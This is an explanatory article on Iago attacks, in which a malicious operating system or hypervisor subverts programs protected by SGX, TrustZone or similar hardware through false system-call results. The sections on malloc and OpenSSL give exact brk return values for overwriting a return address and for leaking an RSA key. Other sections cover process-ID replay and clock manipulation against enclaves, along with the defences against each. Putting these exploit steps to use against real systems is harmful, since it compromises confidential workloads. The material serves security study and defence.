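# Iago attacks: malicious return values from an untrusted operating system

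## What an untrusted operating system still controls

In an Iago attack, a malicious operating system subverts a protected program through the results it returns to it. The operating system cannot read or change the program's memory, because the processor or another trusted layer blocks it. But the program still depends on the operating system to open files, supply memory and report the time. An attacker who controls the operating system can return false results that lead the program to leak its secrets or run code the attacker chooses. Checkoway and Shacham named the attack in their 2013 paper *Iago Attacks*, after the character in Shakespeare's *Othello* who ruins Othello mostly through what he tells him.

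Cloud computing is the main reason to worry about an untrusted operating system, because a company that rents a server runs its programs on an operating system that somebody else administers. *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* (Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, 2014) lists whom such a customer has to trust: the provider's whole software stack, its administrators, anyone with physical access to the machines (including cleaners and security guards), and law enforcement in any country where a copy of the data is stored. Hardware protection is supposed to reduce that list to the processor and the customer's own code.

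### System calls and their results

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the processor, the memory and the devices. An ordinary running program, or process, can compute within its own memory without help, but it must make a system call to use the disk or the network or to get more memory. To make the call, the process puts the number of the service and some arguments in the processor's registers and executes a special instruction. The processor then raises its privilege level and jumps to a fixed place in the kernel. The kernel does the work, and the program resumes with a result. The kernel also decides when each process runs, saving the process's registers when it pauses and restoring them when it resumes.

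Many results are a single number. *Processes and memory*, a chapter of the textbook for MIT's small teaching system xv6, gives the basic examples. `getpid` returns the number that identifies the process, `open` returns a file descriptor (a small integer that the program then uses to refer to the file), and `sbrk` returns the address where newly granted memory starts. Other calls fill a buffer, a stretch of memory that the program has set aside. For example, `read` copies bytes from a file into the buffer and separately returns how many bytes it copied. Some calls return several things. *Emilia*, a 2021 study by Cui, Zhao and Lie of how ordinary programs handle such results, gives the example of `getsockopt`, which looks up a setting of a network connection and returns a status number, a buffer with the setting's value, and the value's length. When a call fails, the kernel returns an error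 code that gives a reason.

On an ordinary machine, a programmer has little reason to doubt any of this. A malicious kernel could read the program's passwords directly from memory, so checking that a new block of memory does not overlap an old one would not protect the program.

### What the hardware takes from the kernel

A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that power. It is a hardware-protected area of execution whose memory no other software on the machine can read or change. The two main kinds are enclaves, which protect one process or part of one (as in Intel's SGX), and confidential virtual machines, which protect an entire virtual machine, including its kernel (as in AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX). The untrusted software beneath the protected code is the host. An enclave's host is the operating system, and a confidential virtual machine's host is the hypervisor, the program that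 runs virtual machines and supplies their devices.

SGX, as Baumann and colleagues describe it, uses access controls to guard an enclave's data while it is in the processor's cache. When the data moves to main memory, the processor encrypts it and adds an integrity check, so that loading altered data causes a fault. On each access, the processor also checks that the page belongs to the enclave and is at the right address. Outside code can enter the enclave only at defined points. If an interrupt stops the enclave, the processor saves the registers in protected memory and gives the operating system substitute values. A remote customer can ask for attestation, a signed statement from the processor of which code it loaded.

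The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and how much physical memory it gets, and it handles all disk and network traffic. SGX code cannot make a system call from inside the enclave. It has to leave, let untrusted code outside make the call, and receive whatever result that code returns. *A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the hardware as offering only fairly coarse memory isolation, with the rest left to software.

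Most developers use a shielding runtime rather than write that software themselves. A shielding runtime is trusted code inside the enclave that checks what passes between the application and the host. A library OS is a shielding runtime that carries out many operating-system functions itself, so that an existing program can run unmodified and fewer requests reach the host. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos as library OSs for SGX that were still under active development in early 2026. Some requests always reach the host, and the set of these requests is the host interface. A confidential virtual machine also has a host interface. Its applications make system calls to a kernel inside the protected area, but that kernel still takes device input and interrupts from the hypervisor. Liu and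 colleagues note that the usual threat model assumes the adversary controls all of those external inputs.

Normally the kernel has authority over the program. Checkoway and Shacham argue that once something prevents the kernel from touching the program's memory, the two become peers that can affect each other only by exchanging messages. The system-call interface then becomes a remote procedure call (RPC) interface, through which a program calls a function on another machine and waits for the reply. A careful programmer checks every reply from an untrusted machine, but nobody designed the Unix system calls with that in mind. Checkoway and Shacham give this as the first reason why the calls are hard to secure.

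Their second reason is that system calls occur in every layer of a program. A programmer may never request memory from the kernel directly, but the standard library does; in the C library they studied, even `printf`, which prints text, may allocate memory. Protecting a program therefore requires understanding the system calls in all of its libraries. The third reason is that programs often use a result for something other than its official meaning, as when a web server mixes its process number into its random-number generator. A check that keeps process numbers correct as identifiers may then miss the property the program relies on.

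### From Overshadow to the name

The problem is older than SGX. *Overshadow* (Chen, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2008) used a modified hypervisor to protect unmodified Linux programs from the Linux kernel under them. The program saw its memory as plain data, but if the kernel touched a page, the hypervisor first encrypted it and stored a cryptographic hash. Before the program used the page again, the hypervisor checked the hash and killed the program if it did not match. The kernel could still move pages to disk and back, but without learning or altering their contents.

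The shim, a small piece of trusted code inside the program, handled the program's system calls. File reads and writes needed elaborate treatment, but most calls needed none, so the shim passed them to the kernel unaltered. These calls, such as `getpid`, were considered to have no interesting side effects. However, Chen and colleagues wrote that the effects of maliciously changing such innocuous-looking calls were "still largely unstudied".

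The same year, two members of the Overshadow team, Ports and Garfinkel, began to study them in *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems*, which examined what each operating system service could do if it were malicious. For example, a program with several threads uses a lock to make sure that only one of them changes some shared data at a time, but a malicious kernel can grant the lock to two threads at once. Because the kernel also schedules the threads, it can make them change the data at the same time, so that correctly written code corrupts its own data. Ports and Garfinkel found similar opportunities for attack in file names, messages between processes, process numbers, the clock, random numbers and user identities. For instance, the kernel could redirect a connection meant for a database to a different program that prints what it receives.

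Ports and Garfinkel proposed verifying the operating system's results where that is easier than producing them. For a lock, each thread sets a flag in protected shared memory when it takes the lock, and checks that the flag was not already set. The kernel still does the difficult part, such as waking the right thread. The check guarantees safety, meaning that only one thread holds the lock at a time, but not that a waiting thread ever gets it. Ports and Garfinkel thought this division would keep the trusted part small, and pointed to Overshadow, which protected memory, files and control flow with under 20,000 lines of code, compared with millions in a typical operating system. For the clock and random numbers, they saw little solution except a trusted source.

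Ports and Garfinkel had been concerned with operating system services, such as locks and clocks, that don't behave as promised. In 2013, Checkoway and Shacham showed that return values can themselves be used to attack a program. A suitable sequence of integers, returned to a program that only requests 100 bytes of memory, can make it run code of the kernel's choosing. They worked on ordinary Linux with an abstract model of Overshadow's protection, and explicitly did not claim to have broken Overshadow itself, which might have special handling that they had overlooked.

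The two papers disagree about how hard the defence is. Checkoway and Shacham did not dispute that checking a result can be easier than computing it, but they argued that the gap is narrower than it looks. To check an address that the kernel returns for new memory, the trusted code may need to know nearly everything the kernel knows about the program's memory. They left open whether a record of fixed size would always suffice or whether it would have to grow as long as the program runs. They were inclined to think that software for untrusted kernels would have to be written for the purpose. A year later, Baumann and colleagues took the opposite approach with Haven, which ran unmodified copies of SQL Server and the Apache web server on a library OS inside an emulated SGX enclave. They claimed that a malicious host could not trick such a program into revealing secrets or executing incorrectly.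 But Orenbach, Raveh and colleagues (2022) still called defence against Iago attacks an open challenge in *Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper*.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In the narrow sense, an Iago attack uses only scalar return values, which are single numbers such as a count, an identifier or an address. Checkoway and Shacham use this sense in their threat model, which includes the number that `read` returns but not the bytes it puts in the buffer. This restriction makes their result more striking, because the kernel needs only these numbers to attack a program.

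Cui and colleagues widen this slightly to include buffers as well as numbers, but only where the operating system alone determines the value. They exclude file contents, because anyone with access to the file could have written them.

In the broad sense, any result that the host supplies can carry an Iago attack, including memory mappings, file contents and the time. Baumann and colleagues already described a general class of threats in which the host may return valid but abnormally high addresses, report an odd number of processors, fail a call that the program assumes will succeed, inject false exceptions, or alter timing to expose a hidden bug. Van Bulck and colleagues extend the idea from system calls to every call that leaves an enclave. They treat Iago attacks as one part of a larger problem, since a program can also trust pointers to its start-up arguments, which no system call returned.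 Orenbach and colleagues use the broadest definition, which covers any TEE and lets the adversary change a service's behaviour in any way, so a tampered file counts. *Ringmaster* (2026), a design for enclaves on Arm's TrustZone hardware, also describes Iago attacks involving the file system and the network, and notes that encryption and authentication can mitigate many of them.

The broad definition is useful for defending a program, because a false clock reading can make the program go wrong just as a false memory address can. The narrower definitions are better for measurement because they isolate the results that encryption can't protect. The kernel is the legitimate source of file descriptors and memory addresses, so there is no earlier, authentic version to compare them with.

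Under any of these definitions, a false result is harmless by itself. According to Cui and colleagues, an Iago vulnerability exists when code fails to check a result from the host and then uses it unsafely. A program that compares a returned length with the size of its buffer is therefore not vulnerable to a false length. Much code is also safe without any checks, because of how it uses the result. Ports and Garfinkel observed that programs mostly respond to a failed call by ignoring the error, trying again or stopping, so a false reason for the failure seldom endangers a secret. Which uses are unsafe depends on the attacker's goal. Cui and colleagues looked for corrupted pointers, which can give an attacker control of the program. They did not look for misuse of process numbers and timestamps, though they acknowledged that it is also unsafe.

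### Cases at the edge of the definition

A kernel that never schedules the program denies it service, which is not an Iago attack. Checkoway and Shacham exclude denial of service because a malicious kernel could always crash or refuse to boot, and Overshadow, Haven and GateKeeper also exclude it. Cases where a false result makes the program crash are harder to classify. Ports and Garfinkel consider it acceptable for a program to stop, as long as it did not continue in a wrong state. Cui and colleagues apply much the same standard in their testing tool, which discards crashes from failed assertions (the program's own sanity checks) and keeps those from corrupted memory.

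Side-channel attacks are also distinct from Iago attacks. In a side-channel attack, the host observes the program from outside, for example by timing it or noting which pages of memory it touches, and infers a secret while the program computes exactly what it should. Under SGX, the operating system still learns the page address at every page fault. An Iago attack instead feeds the program false data to change what it computes. An attacker may well combine the two. Cui and colleagues mention that data from a faulty memory read, which the attacker cannot see directly, may later leak through a side channel.

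A malicious machine at the other end of a network connection can send any data, and so can a host that impersonates it. Programs faced this danger long before TEEs, and encrypted protocols such as TLS (and its predecessor SSL) address it by authenticating the other side and detecting altered data. For this reason Chen and colleagues left network traffic out of Overshadow, and Checkoway and Shacham treat the kernel as an ordinary network adversary for network traffic. But TLS protects only the data sent over the connection. The local kernel still reports how many bytes have arrived, and if the program trusts a false count, that is an Iago attack even in the narrow sense.

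Even if a program encrypts and authenticates its files, the host can return last month's version of a file in place of today's. The old file passes every integrity check on its contents because the data is genuine. In an example from Ports and Garfinkel, the host replaces a patched program with an earlier version that still contains a buffer overflow. Definitions differ on whether this is an Iago attack. It is not one for Checkoway and Shacham, because no scalar return value is false, and the rule of Cui and colleagues excludes file contents. It is one under the definition of Orenbach and colleagues, because a file system that returns stale data is not behaving correctly. To detect the swap, the program needs a trusted record of which version is the latest, kept where the host cannot roll it back along with the file. Ports and Garfinkel proposed using a small amount of storage inside the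 hypervisor for this.

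## False memory addresses that take over a program calling malloc

Checkoway and Shacham used a few false integers to take over a program that requests 100 bytes through `malloc`, the C library's standard function for obtaining memory. This attack gives the kernel full control of the program, while a milder attack in *Iago Attacks* uses repeated process numbers to let the kernel replay a recorded web session. Checkoway and Shacham developed the memory attack in stages, beginning with a program that makes the vulnerable system calls itself.

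### A stack address returned as new memory

The addresses a process can use to refer to memory make up its address space. Different parts of this space hold the program's code, its libraries, the heap (memory the program obtains as it runs) and the stack. The stack holds the working data of functions that have started but not finished. When one function calls another, the processor also saves a return address on the stack. This is the address of the instruction to run once the called function finishes, so anyone who can change it can decide what the program runs next.

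The system call `mmap` adds a new region to the address space. The program usually states only how much memory it needs, and the kernel chooses the address and returns it. In the first example from Checkoway and Shacham, a program obtains 1,024 bytes with `mmap` and then calls `read` to fill them from a file. If the kernel returns an address inside the stack, `read` overwrites up to 1,024 bytes of the stack, possibly including a return address, with data that the kernel supplies. Memory protection does not prevent this, because the program itself told the kernel to write the data there.

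The kernel still can't add its own code to the program, so it has to reuse code that is already there. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who controls the stack fills it with return addresses, each of which leads to a short fragment of the program's code that ends in a return instruction. These fragments, called gadgets, run one after another in the attacker's order. *SmashEx* (2021), which attacks the way SGX enclaves handle exceptions, uses the same technique inside an enclave.

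Few programs call `mmap` and `read` in this way directly, but the C library does. Functions such as `fread`, `fgets` and `scanf` read a file through a buffer that holds one block of the file system, typically 4,096 bytes. The library obtains the buffer with `mmap` and fills it with `read`, so the kernel can return a stack address here too. Any program that reads a file through these functions is therefore vulnerable. A program that only calls `malloc` reads nothing, so the attack on it needs a further stage.

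### How malloc learns where the heap is

Checkoway and Shacham studied the allocator in EGLIBC, a C library. The allocator divides the heap into chunks and keeps its records in the heap, next to the program's data. Each chunk has a size field four bytes after its start, and the memory the program receives begins four bytes after that. All chunk sizes are multiples of eight, so the lowest bit of the size field isn't needed to store the size. The allocator sets this bit to 1 if the preceding chunk is in use, which adds 1 to the stored number.

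The top chunk is the unused memory at the end of the heap. To satisfy a request from it, the allocator cuts a piece off its beginning and writes a new size for what remains. Suppose the heap starts at address S and ends at address E, and the request takes up nb bytes, including the allocator's own records. The remaining top chunk then starts at S + nb and has size E - S - nb. Its size field is four bytes after its start, and the allocator adds 1 to the size to record that the piece before it is in use. The allocator therefore writes E - S - nb + 1 at address S + nb + 4.

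With an honest kernel, this write puts a harmless record in newly obtained memory. But the allocator gets both S and E from the kernel, so a malicious kernel can choose these two numbers to control what the allocator writes and where.

The allocator gets heap addresses through `brk`, the system call that moves the program break, the address where the heap ends. The program passes the requested break, and the kernel returns the resulting one. If the program passes zero, the kernel only returns the current break. The library function `sbrk` makes these calls for the allocator. It stores the break the kernel last returned in a variable, and it reports failure if the new break is lower than the one it requested.

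On the first call to `malloc`, the library has no stored break, so `sbrk` asks for the current one. The kernel returns S - 1. Next, `sbrk` requests enough memory for the program's 100 bytes and some spare room, and the kernel grants exactly what it requested. The allocator now takes S - 1 as the start of the heap. Since its chunks must start at a multiple of eight, it moves the start up by one byte to S, and then requests a little more memory so that the heap will end on a page boundary. (A page is the unit in which the kernel hands out memory, 4,096 bytes here.)

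This time the kernel returns E, which is lower than the requested address. The allocator treats this as a failed request for extra memory and continues with what it has. It still needs the heap's end address, so it calls `sbrk` again with an increase of zero. This call returns the stored break without reaching the kernel. The stored break is now E, even though `sbrk` has just reported the request that produced E as a failure. The allocator then uses E as the end of the heap without checking that it comes after the start.

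### The worked example

The kernel chooses S and E so that the write replaces a return address on the stack. Let A be the location of that return address, and F the address of the function that should run instead. Setting S = A - nb - 4 puts the write at A, and setting E = S + F + nb makes the written value F + 1.

For the 100-byte program, the allocator adds four bytes for its records. The total of 104 is already a multiple of eight, so nb = 104. In the test of Checkoway and Shacham, the return address was at 0xbfffe03c (the prefix 0x marks a number in base 16), and the replacement function was at 0xb7ef2010. These give S = 0xbfffdfd0 and E = 0x77ef0048. The kernel needed to give three answers:

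| Call | Break requested | Break returned | Effect in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| `brk`, first | 0 (a query) | 0xbfffdfcf | The current break is S - 1 |
| `brk`, second | 0xc001efcf | 0xc001efcf | The request has succeeded |
| `brk`, third | 0xc001f000 | 0x77ef0048 | The request has failed, and the current break is E |

The end of this heap lies far below its start, so E - S should be negative. But the 32-bit arithmetic is unsigned, so the result wraps around to 0xb7ef2078, a very large positive size, and the allocator's check for enough memory passes. The allocator then subtracts 104, adds 1 for the flag, and writes the result, 0xb7ef2011, at 0xbfffe03c, overwriting the return address.

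This method limits both where the kernel can write and what values it can write. The allocator writes only to addresses that are four more than a multiple of eight. Return addresses happen to meet this condition because the compiler, gcc, aligns the stack before each function call. The flag makes the written value one more than the function's address, so the program enters the function one byte late. In this case the first byte is a complete instruction that saves a register for the function's caller, and skipping it does no harm because the function will never return to a caller.

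Checkoway and Shacham chose the function `gets`, which reads a line of input through the library's standard buffer. The program now makes the `mmap` and `read` calls it originally lacked, so it is open to the simpler attack with a stack address.

### The private key of an OpenSSL server

The false heap works only on the first call to `malloc`, which is often too early to be useful because a server may not have loaded its secrets yet. The kernel could use return-oriented programming to make the server load them, but it would then have to reproduce much of the server's normal work. Checkoway and Shacham therefore looked for a way to take control later, and tried it on `s_server`, a small server program that comes with the OpenSSL encryption library. The server accepts TLS connections, decrypts what arrives and prints it. They assume the kernel cannot read the server's private key, either in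 its file on disk or in the server's memory.

This attack relies on the allocator calling `mmap` when the kernel refuses to extend the heap, because the kernel can choose the address that `mmap` returns. The kernel therefore makes the heap just large enough to last until the server requests the buffer that the attack targets. In the test, the kernel answered the first `brk` calls so that the server had a heap of 77,824 bytes. When a client connected, the server requested 16,384 bytes for decrypted data, which was more than the heap had free. The kernel refused to extend the heap, then answered the `mmap` call with an address on the stack.

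The attacker sent the data from an ordinary OpenSSL client over a valid TLS connection. The server decrypted the message correctly, wrote it over its own stack, and then printed the private exponent, the secret number in its RSA key. TLS did not prevent this because the client and the kernel were part of the same attack.

The allocator does not always call the kernel at the right time for the attack. If a program obtains a lot of memory at the start and releases it, the allocator can satisfy later requests without the kernel. The false end of the heap must also fall on a page boundary, or a later check in this version of the allocator stops the program. Checkoway and Shacham acknowledge that the kernel can't always make the heap run out at exactly the right request, though it may be able to do so a few requests early.

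The malicious kernel took little work to build. It was the Debian version of Linux 2.6.32 with 141 lines added or deleted in the kernel proper. A loadable module contained 354 lines of common code, and each of the two attacks needed 111 more, for a total of 717. Much of this code only prevented timing errors inside the kernel. The `read` call needed no change because ordinary input redirection and network connections could deliver the data.

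### How far the result extends

The exact numbers apply to one allocator on 32-bit Linux. On 64-bit systems the allocator's size fields are usually eight bytes long, so the positions change, and another allocator may learn the limits of the heap differently. Checkoway and Shacham say that the method depends heavily on how `malloc` works internally. The attack with `mmap` and `read` needs only a program that writes to the address it receives without checking that the memory there is unused.

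Checkoway and Shacham also switched off address-space layout randomization, which places the stack and libraries at unpredictable addresses each time a program starts. This matters because the attack required knowing where the return address and the replacement function were. But it is a weaker objection to this attack than to one from outside, because the kernel normally creates the process and decides where everything goes. They ask how a protection system could be sure that the kernel had randomized the layout. They suggest that trusted code could rearrange the program at startup, but add that attackers have often coped with uncertain layouts.

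It is unclear whether the attacks would work on a complete protection system, since the tests used only an abstract model of Overshadow, and Checkoway and Shacham did not claim to have broken Overshadow itself. The real Overshadow replaces `read` with memory mappings for protected files, so the simplest attack would not work on those files unchanged. The tests do show that protecting a program's memory is not enough if the program still accepts any address the kernel returns.

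### Checking for overlap

The obvious defence is to compare each new address with the memory the program already uses. *TrustShadow* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2017) does this for unmodified Linux programs on Arm processors. Arm's TrustZone divides the machine into a secure world and a normal world. TrustShadow runs the protected program in the secure world beside a small runtime, which forwards the program's system calls to Linux in the normal world and checks the results.

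The runtime compares every address that `mmap` or `brk` returns with the program's current memory map, and kills the program if it finds an overlap. It treats the stack as running from the current stack pointer to the top of the program's address space. It tracks the extent of the heap from earlier `brk` results, and records every successful `mmap` and every release of memory. The check is therefore stateful, meaning it needs a trusted record of earlier calls. A stateless check, which uses only fixed rules and the call's own arguments, would catch some of the false answers above. In the usual layout of 32-bit Linux, for example, the second `brk` answer in the table lies beyond the address space that a program can use. But a stack address returned by `mmap` is within that space, so the runtime needs a record of the program's memory to detect that the address is taken.

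The code size and slowdown seem modest. The secure-world code was about 5,300 lines, and mapping 64 megabytes took 784 microseconds, compared with 559 on plain Linux. The 225-microsecond difference includes all the extra time spent going through the runtime, so the address comparison itself takes less than that.

*InkTag*, by Hofmann, Kim and colleagues, presented another version of this check at the same 2013 conference as *Iago Attacks*. InkTag uses a trusted hypervisor, and the protected program keeps a list of its memory regions in order of address. When the untrusted kernel returns a new address, it must also identify the entry that comes immediately before it in the list. The program then checks that the new region fits between that entry and the next one. If the kernel identifies the wrong entry, the region does not fit and the check fails. Because the kernel does the searching, the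 program needs no elaborate data structure to make the check fast.

Checkoway and Shacham had already objected to overlap checks because programs sometimes map memory over an existing region on purpose. The code that loads shared libraries commonly does this, reserving one large region for a library and then mapping the library's parts over it. A rule that kills the program at every overlap would break such programs, and Guan and colleagues describe no exception for them. However, a program can replace an existing region on purpose only by naming the exact address in its call, which Hofmann and colleagues note application code seldom does. A more complicated check that also looks at the call's arguments can therefore allow an overlap the program requested and reject one the kernel chose.

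Their other objection is more serious. Checkoway and Shacham believed that variants of the attack could work without any overlap at the time of the call. The stack grows downwards as functions call one another, and a program that parses deeply nested input can make it grow a long way. They cite earlier work in which a real program's stack grew until it ran into another region, even on an honest kernel. A malicious kernel could make this easier by placing new memory just below the stack. TrustShadow's rule, as Guan and colleagues describe it, would accept such an address because it counts only the part of the stack then in use. To prevent this, the runtime would have to reserve room for the stack to grow and stop the program if the stack went past that limit.

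### Memory inside an SGX enclave

SGX removes most of the opportunity for this attack, because an enclave does not have to accept memory at an address the host chooses. The software that creates an enclave gives it a fixed range of addresses. In the first version of SGX, according to Intel's account of the second, the developer also had to allocate all of the enclave's memory when the enclave was created. An allocator inside such an enclave divides up a heap that already exists. If the program calls `brk` or `mmap` for more memory, trusted code in the enclave can supply it from this reserved memory. The limits S and E then come from the enclave's own layout and do not depend on a value returned by the host.

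Hofmann and colleagues considered something similar for InkTag. A protected program could choose all its own addresses, ask the kernel for memory only at those addresses, and refuse anything else. They rejected the idea because it would have brought a significant part of an operating system's work into trusted code. A library OS already does much of that work inside the enclave, so managing addresses there adds less.

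Because the range is fixed, an enclave can also check whether an address lies inside it with two comparisons and no record of earlier calls. The check is still necessary when the enclave takes a buffer address from the host, because enclave code can read and write memory outside its range. *SmashEx* points out that SGX even lets an enclave use a stack there. If the enclave mistakes outside memory for its own, it may write secrets where the host can read them. If the host supplies an inside address for a buffer that should be outside, the enclave may overwrite its own data, much as the program in the first example overwrote its stack.

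Allocating all memory in advance is awkward for ordinary software. *Binary Compatibility For SGX Enclaves* (2020) notes that applications often need to change the size or permissions of their memory, for example when they load a library while running. The second version of SGX therefore allows an enclave to grow, but splits the work between the host and the enclave. The host adds a page with the EAUG instruction. According to the instruction's reference entry, *EAUG*, the processor fills the page with zeros, records its address, and blocks access to it until the enclave confirms the addition with a second instruction, such as EACCEPT. The host still decides whether to supply physical memory, but the enclave can leave a page unaccepted if the host adds it at an address the enclave did not request.

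*BesFS* (2018), a file system for enclaves, points out that the common C library obtains large blocks through a form of `mmap` for which the kernel must supply zeroed memory. A malicious kernel could instead return an unused region that already contained data. The address would pass every test for overlap, but a program that relied on the zeros would start from values the kernel had chosen. EAUG prevents this because the processor clears the page itself.

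Even a correct address is not sufficient if the host can change which physical memory it maps to. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates to physical memory through page tables that the kernel normally controls. A kernel could return an unused virtual address and then map it to the physical page that holds the stack. Writing to the new memory would then overwrite the stack, even though no two of the program's virtual regions overlapped. TrustShadow prevents this by keeping the page tables in the secure world and checking each page that Linux proposes. SGX prevents it in hardware. *Binary Compatibility For SGX Enclaves* explains that the processor raises a fault if software maps the same physical page at more than one enclave address.

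The opposite arrangement, two physical pages for one virtual address, is also dangerous. *SERVAS! Secure Enclaves via RISC-V Authenticryption Shield* (2021), which presents an enclave design for RISC-V processors, describes how an operating system with two valid pages for the same address could silently swap them to return old data to the enclave. The design therefore requires that each virtual page have at most one valid physical page at any time, and the paper describes this rule as especially important where an enclave's memory grows and shrinks. An SGX runtime that adds memory while running must also track which pages it has accepted, and refuse to accept one again unless it has released it first. Otherwise, the host could remove a page in use and offer a blank one at the same address, erasing whatever the program had stored there.

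## Repeated process IDs and false clocks

A malicious kernel can use a false process ID or a false time to make a program repeat an action that should happen once, or accept an expired permission. It cannot use these values to overwrite memory, as it does with false addresses in the `malloc` attack. The web-session replay that Checkoway and Shacham describe relies on `getpid` and `time` returning repeated values.

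### A recorded session replayed to Apache

The target is the Apache web server with mod_ssl, an extension that handles encrypted connections through the OpenSSL library. An SSL connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server each send an unencrypted random number. In the usual configuration at the time, the client also chose a secret value, encrypted it with the server's public key, and sent it to the server. Both sides then calculated the session's keys from these three values.

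Someone who records the client's packets can send them to the server again. This normally fails because the server chooses a new random number (the server random), calculates different keys and rejects the old packets. Every other input to the keys comes from the client, so the server random is the server's only protection against replay.

OpenSSL generates the server random from an entropy pool, a store of unpredictable data. Apache's parent process fills the pool with data from the kernel when it starts. It then forks, creating child processes that handle the requests, and each child inherits an identical copy of the pool. To avoid generating the same numbers as its siblings, each child mixes in its process number and the time in seconds. Neither is secret, but the combination normally differs from child to child. The attack removes that difference:

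1. A real client connects to a new child process. The kernel records the client's packets, along with the process number and time it gave the child.
2. The kernel fakes a network connection to another new child.
3. When this child calls `getpid` and `time`, the kernel returns the recorded values. The child's pool now matches the first child's, so it generates the same server random.
4. The kernel sends the recorded packets. The child calculates the same keys, accepts the connection and passes the decrypted request to the web application.

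A child's pool changes as it handles connections, so the kernel needs a fresh child for each replay. It can get one by crashing a child, because the parent then forks a replacement with the original pool.

The kernel never learns the keys or reads the request, so it can only repeat what an authorised user did. In Checkoway and Shacham's example, it turns one PayPal transfer into several of the same amount. The web application can prevent this by giving each transfer a unique number and refusing duplicates. A trusted clock would also limit the attack, because the kernel would have to replay the session within the same second instead of at any later time. As evidence that the attack is feasible, Checkoway and Shacham cite an experiment in which Ristenpart and Yilek achieved essentially the same replay by rewinding a virtual machine to an earlier state.

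### The process number as a nonce

Apache used the process ID as a nonce, a number that must never repeat, but even an honest kernel doesn't guarantee that process IDs won't repeat. As Checkoway and Shacham point out, a kernel could reasonably give a replacement child the ID of the child that crashed, so a check that each ID correctly identifies one running process would not detect the reuse.

For this reason, two defences that Ports and Garfinkel had proposed for Overshadow do not stop the attack. The first gives each process a secure ID, separate from the kernel's number, so that signals (short notifications sent to a process) reach the right process. But Apache still mixes the kernel's number into its pool. The second has trusted code supply the random data whenever a program reads `/dev/random`, the Linux file that provides it. This gives the parent a good pool, but the children never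 read the file, and may not be able to, because Apache can run them with restricted privileges.

A library OS can assign its own process numbers, as Gramine does, with no relation to the host's. This stops the kernel from dictating the answer to `getpid`, but Apache would still depend on the library OS never giving two children the same number. Gramine also numbers the main process 1 in every instance, so the number cannot distinguish one run of a program from the next. A more reliable repair is for each child to add fresh random data to its pool after the fork, so that it no longer matters whether the process number or the time repeats.

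### Randomness and time inside an enclave

An enclave can get random data without asking the host. Intel processors have an instruction, RDRAND, that returns a random number, and Gramine uses it as the only source of random bytes in SGX enclaves. No comparable instruction gives the date. Intel offered a function called `sgx_get_trusted_time`, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, notes that a compromised operating system could delay its answers, so that a genuine time would be out of date when the enclave received it. Intel states on a support page last reviewed in August 2021 that enclaves on Linux servers cannot get trusted time through the SGX interfaces.

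The processor also has a timestamp counter, a register that increases at a fixed rate. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) explains that the first version of SGX relied on the operating system to read this counter. In the second version, an enclave can read it directly, and the host cannot change it while the enclave runs without interruption. But the host can interrupt the enclave, change the counter and then resume the enclave.

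Interruptions would be a problem even with a perfect clock. Gramine's developers note that SGX gives an enclave no way to control or verify when the host schedules it. An enclave could check that a permission is still valid, be paused for an hour, and then act on the permission as if no time had passed.

Runtime developers mostly warn about the clock rather than protect it. Gramine's feature list, last substantially updated in November 2023, states that the date and time in SGX "cannot be trusted" and that there is currently no solution. Fortanix named its time function *insecure_time*. Oasis, a blockchain platform, warns developers that its timestamp "MUST NOT be trusted", but it also stores the last reading and reports an error if the clock runs backwards. This check cannot detect a clock that runs slowly or jumps ahead, and restarting the enclave erases the stored reading. Such warnings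 can help someone writing new enclave code, but they don't protect an unmodified program in a library OS, which calls `time` and trusts the result.

Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) describe measuring elapsed time and acting on it as a common security-critical operation. If the host sets the clock back, a program may accept an expired credential. A slow clock can be just as harmful. Suppose a server holds a lease that gives it the sole right to change some data for ten seconds. If its clock runs slowly, it may keep writing after the lease has passed to another server, and the two can corrupt the data.

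### Asking a remote server for the time

An enclave can instead get the time from a server it trusts and use cryptography to verify the reply. The host still carries the messages, so it can delay a reply, but it can't alter one without detection.

The effect of a delay follows from the way the Network Time Protocol (NTP) compares two clocks. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *TriHaRd*, use a simplified version. The enclave sends a request at time T1 by its own clock. The server receives it at T2 and replies at T3 by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at T4 by the enclave's clock. The enclave then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

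θ = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

Suppose the enclave's clock is right, the request takes a seconds to arrive, and the reply takes b seconds. Then T2 − T1 = a and T3 − T4 = −b, so θ = (a − b) / 2. The estimate is correct only if a = b. If the host delays the reply by ten seconds, the enclave calculates that its clock is five seconds fast, even though every message is genuine.

The error is at most half of the total travel time a + b, so the enclave could limit it by rejecting slow replies. But the enclave has to measure the travel time with its own clock, which the host may have slowed down. So even if a remote server supplies the date, the enclave still needs a trustworthy local way to measure short intervals.

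Some systems don't authenticate the time. Evervault's *how we built enclaves resolving clock drift in nitro enclaves* describes a service that copied the host's time into the enclave's clock every five minutes. This corrected ordinary clock drift to within about a millisecond, but it also let the host set the enclave's time. Evervault planned to switch to authenticated time from a remote server.

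### Slowing and speeding an enclave's clock

*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposes that a group of enclaves keep time together. Each enclave counts time with the processor's timestamp counter and uses a feature of newer SGX hardware to detect when the host has interrupted it. After an interruption, it treats its own timestamp as unreliable and requests timestamps from the other enclaves. It contacts a remote time server only if none of them can supply one.

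Each enclave must first measure how many counter ticks make a second. It asks the time server to wait for a stated period before replying, and counts the ticks until the reply arrives. Bettinger and colleagues used waits of zero and one second. The network delay adds about the same number of ticks to both counts, so subtracting the zero-second count from the one-second count should leave the number of ticks in one second.

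They attacked this step by delaying only some of the replies. The messages are encrypted, but the host can tell a one-second wait from an immediate reply by timing the replies. Adding 100 milliseconds to the one-second replies made the enclave count 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second. The enclave therefore calculated the counter's rate as 3,191 million ticks per second instead of the true 2,900 million, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. Delaying the immediate replies instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds every second.

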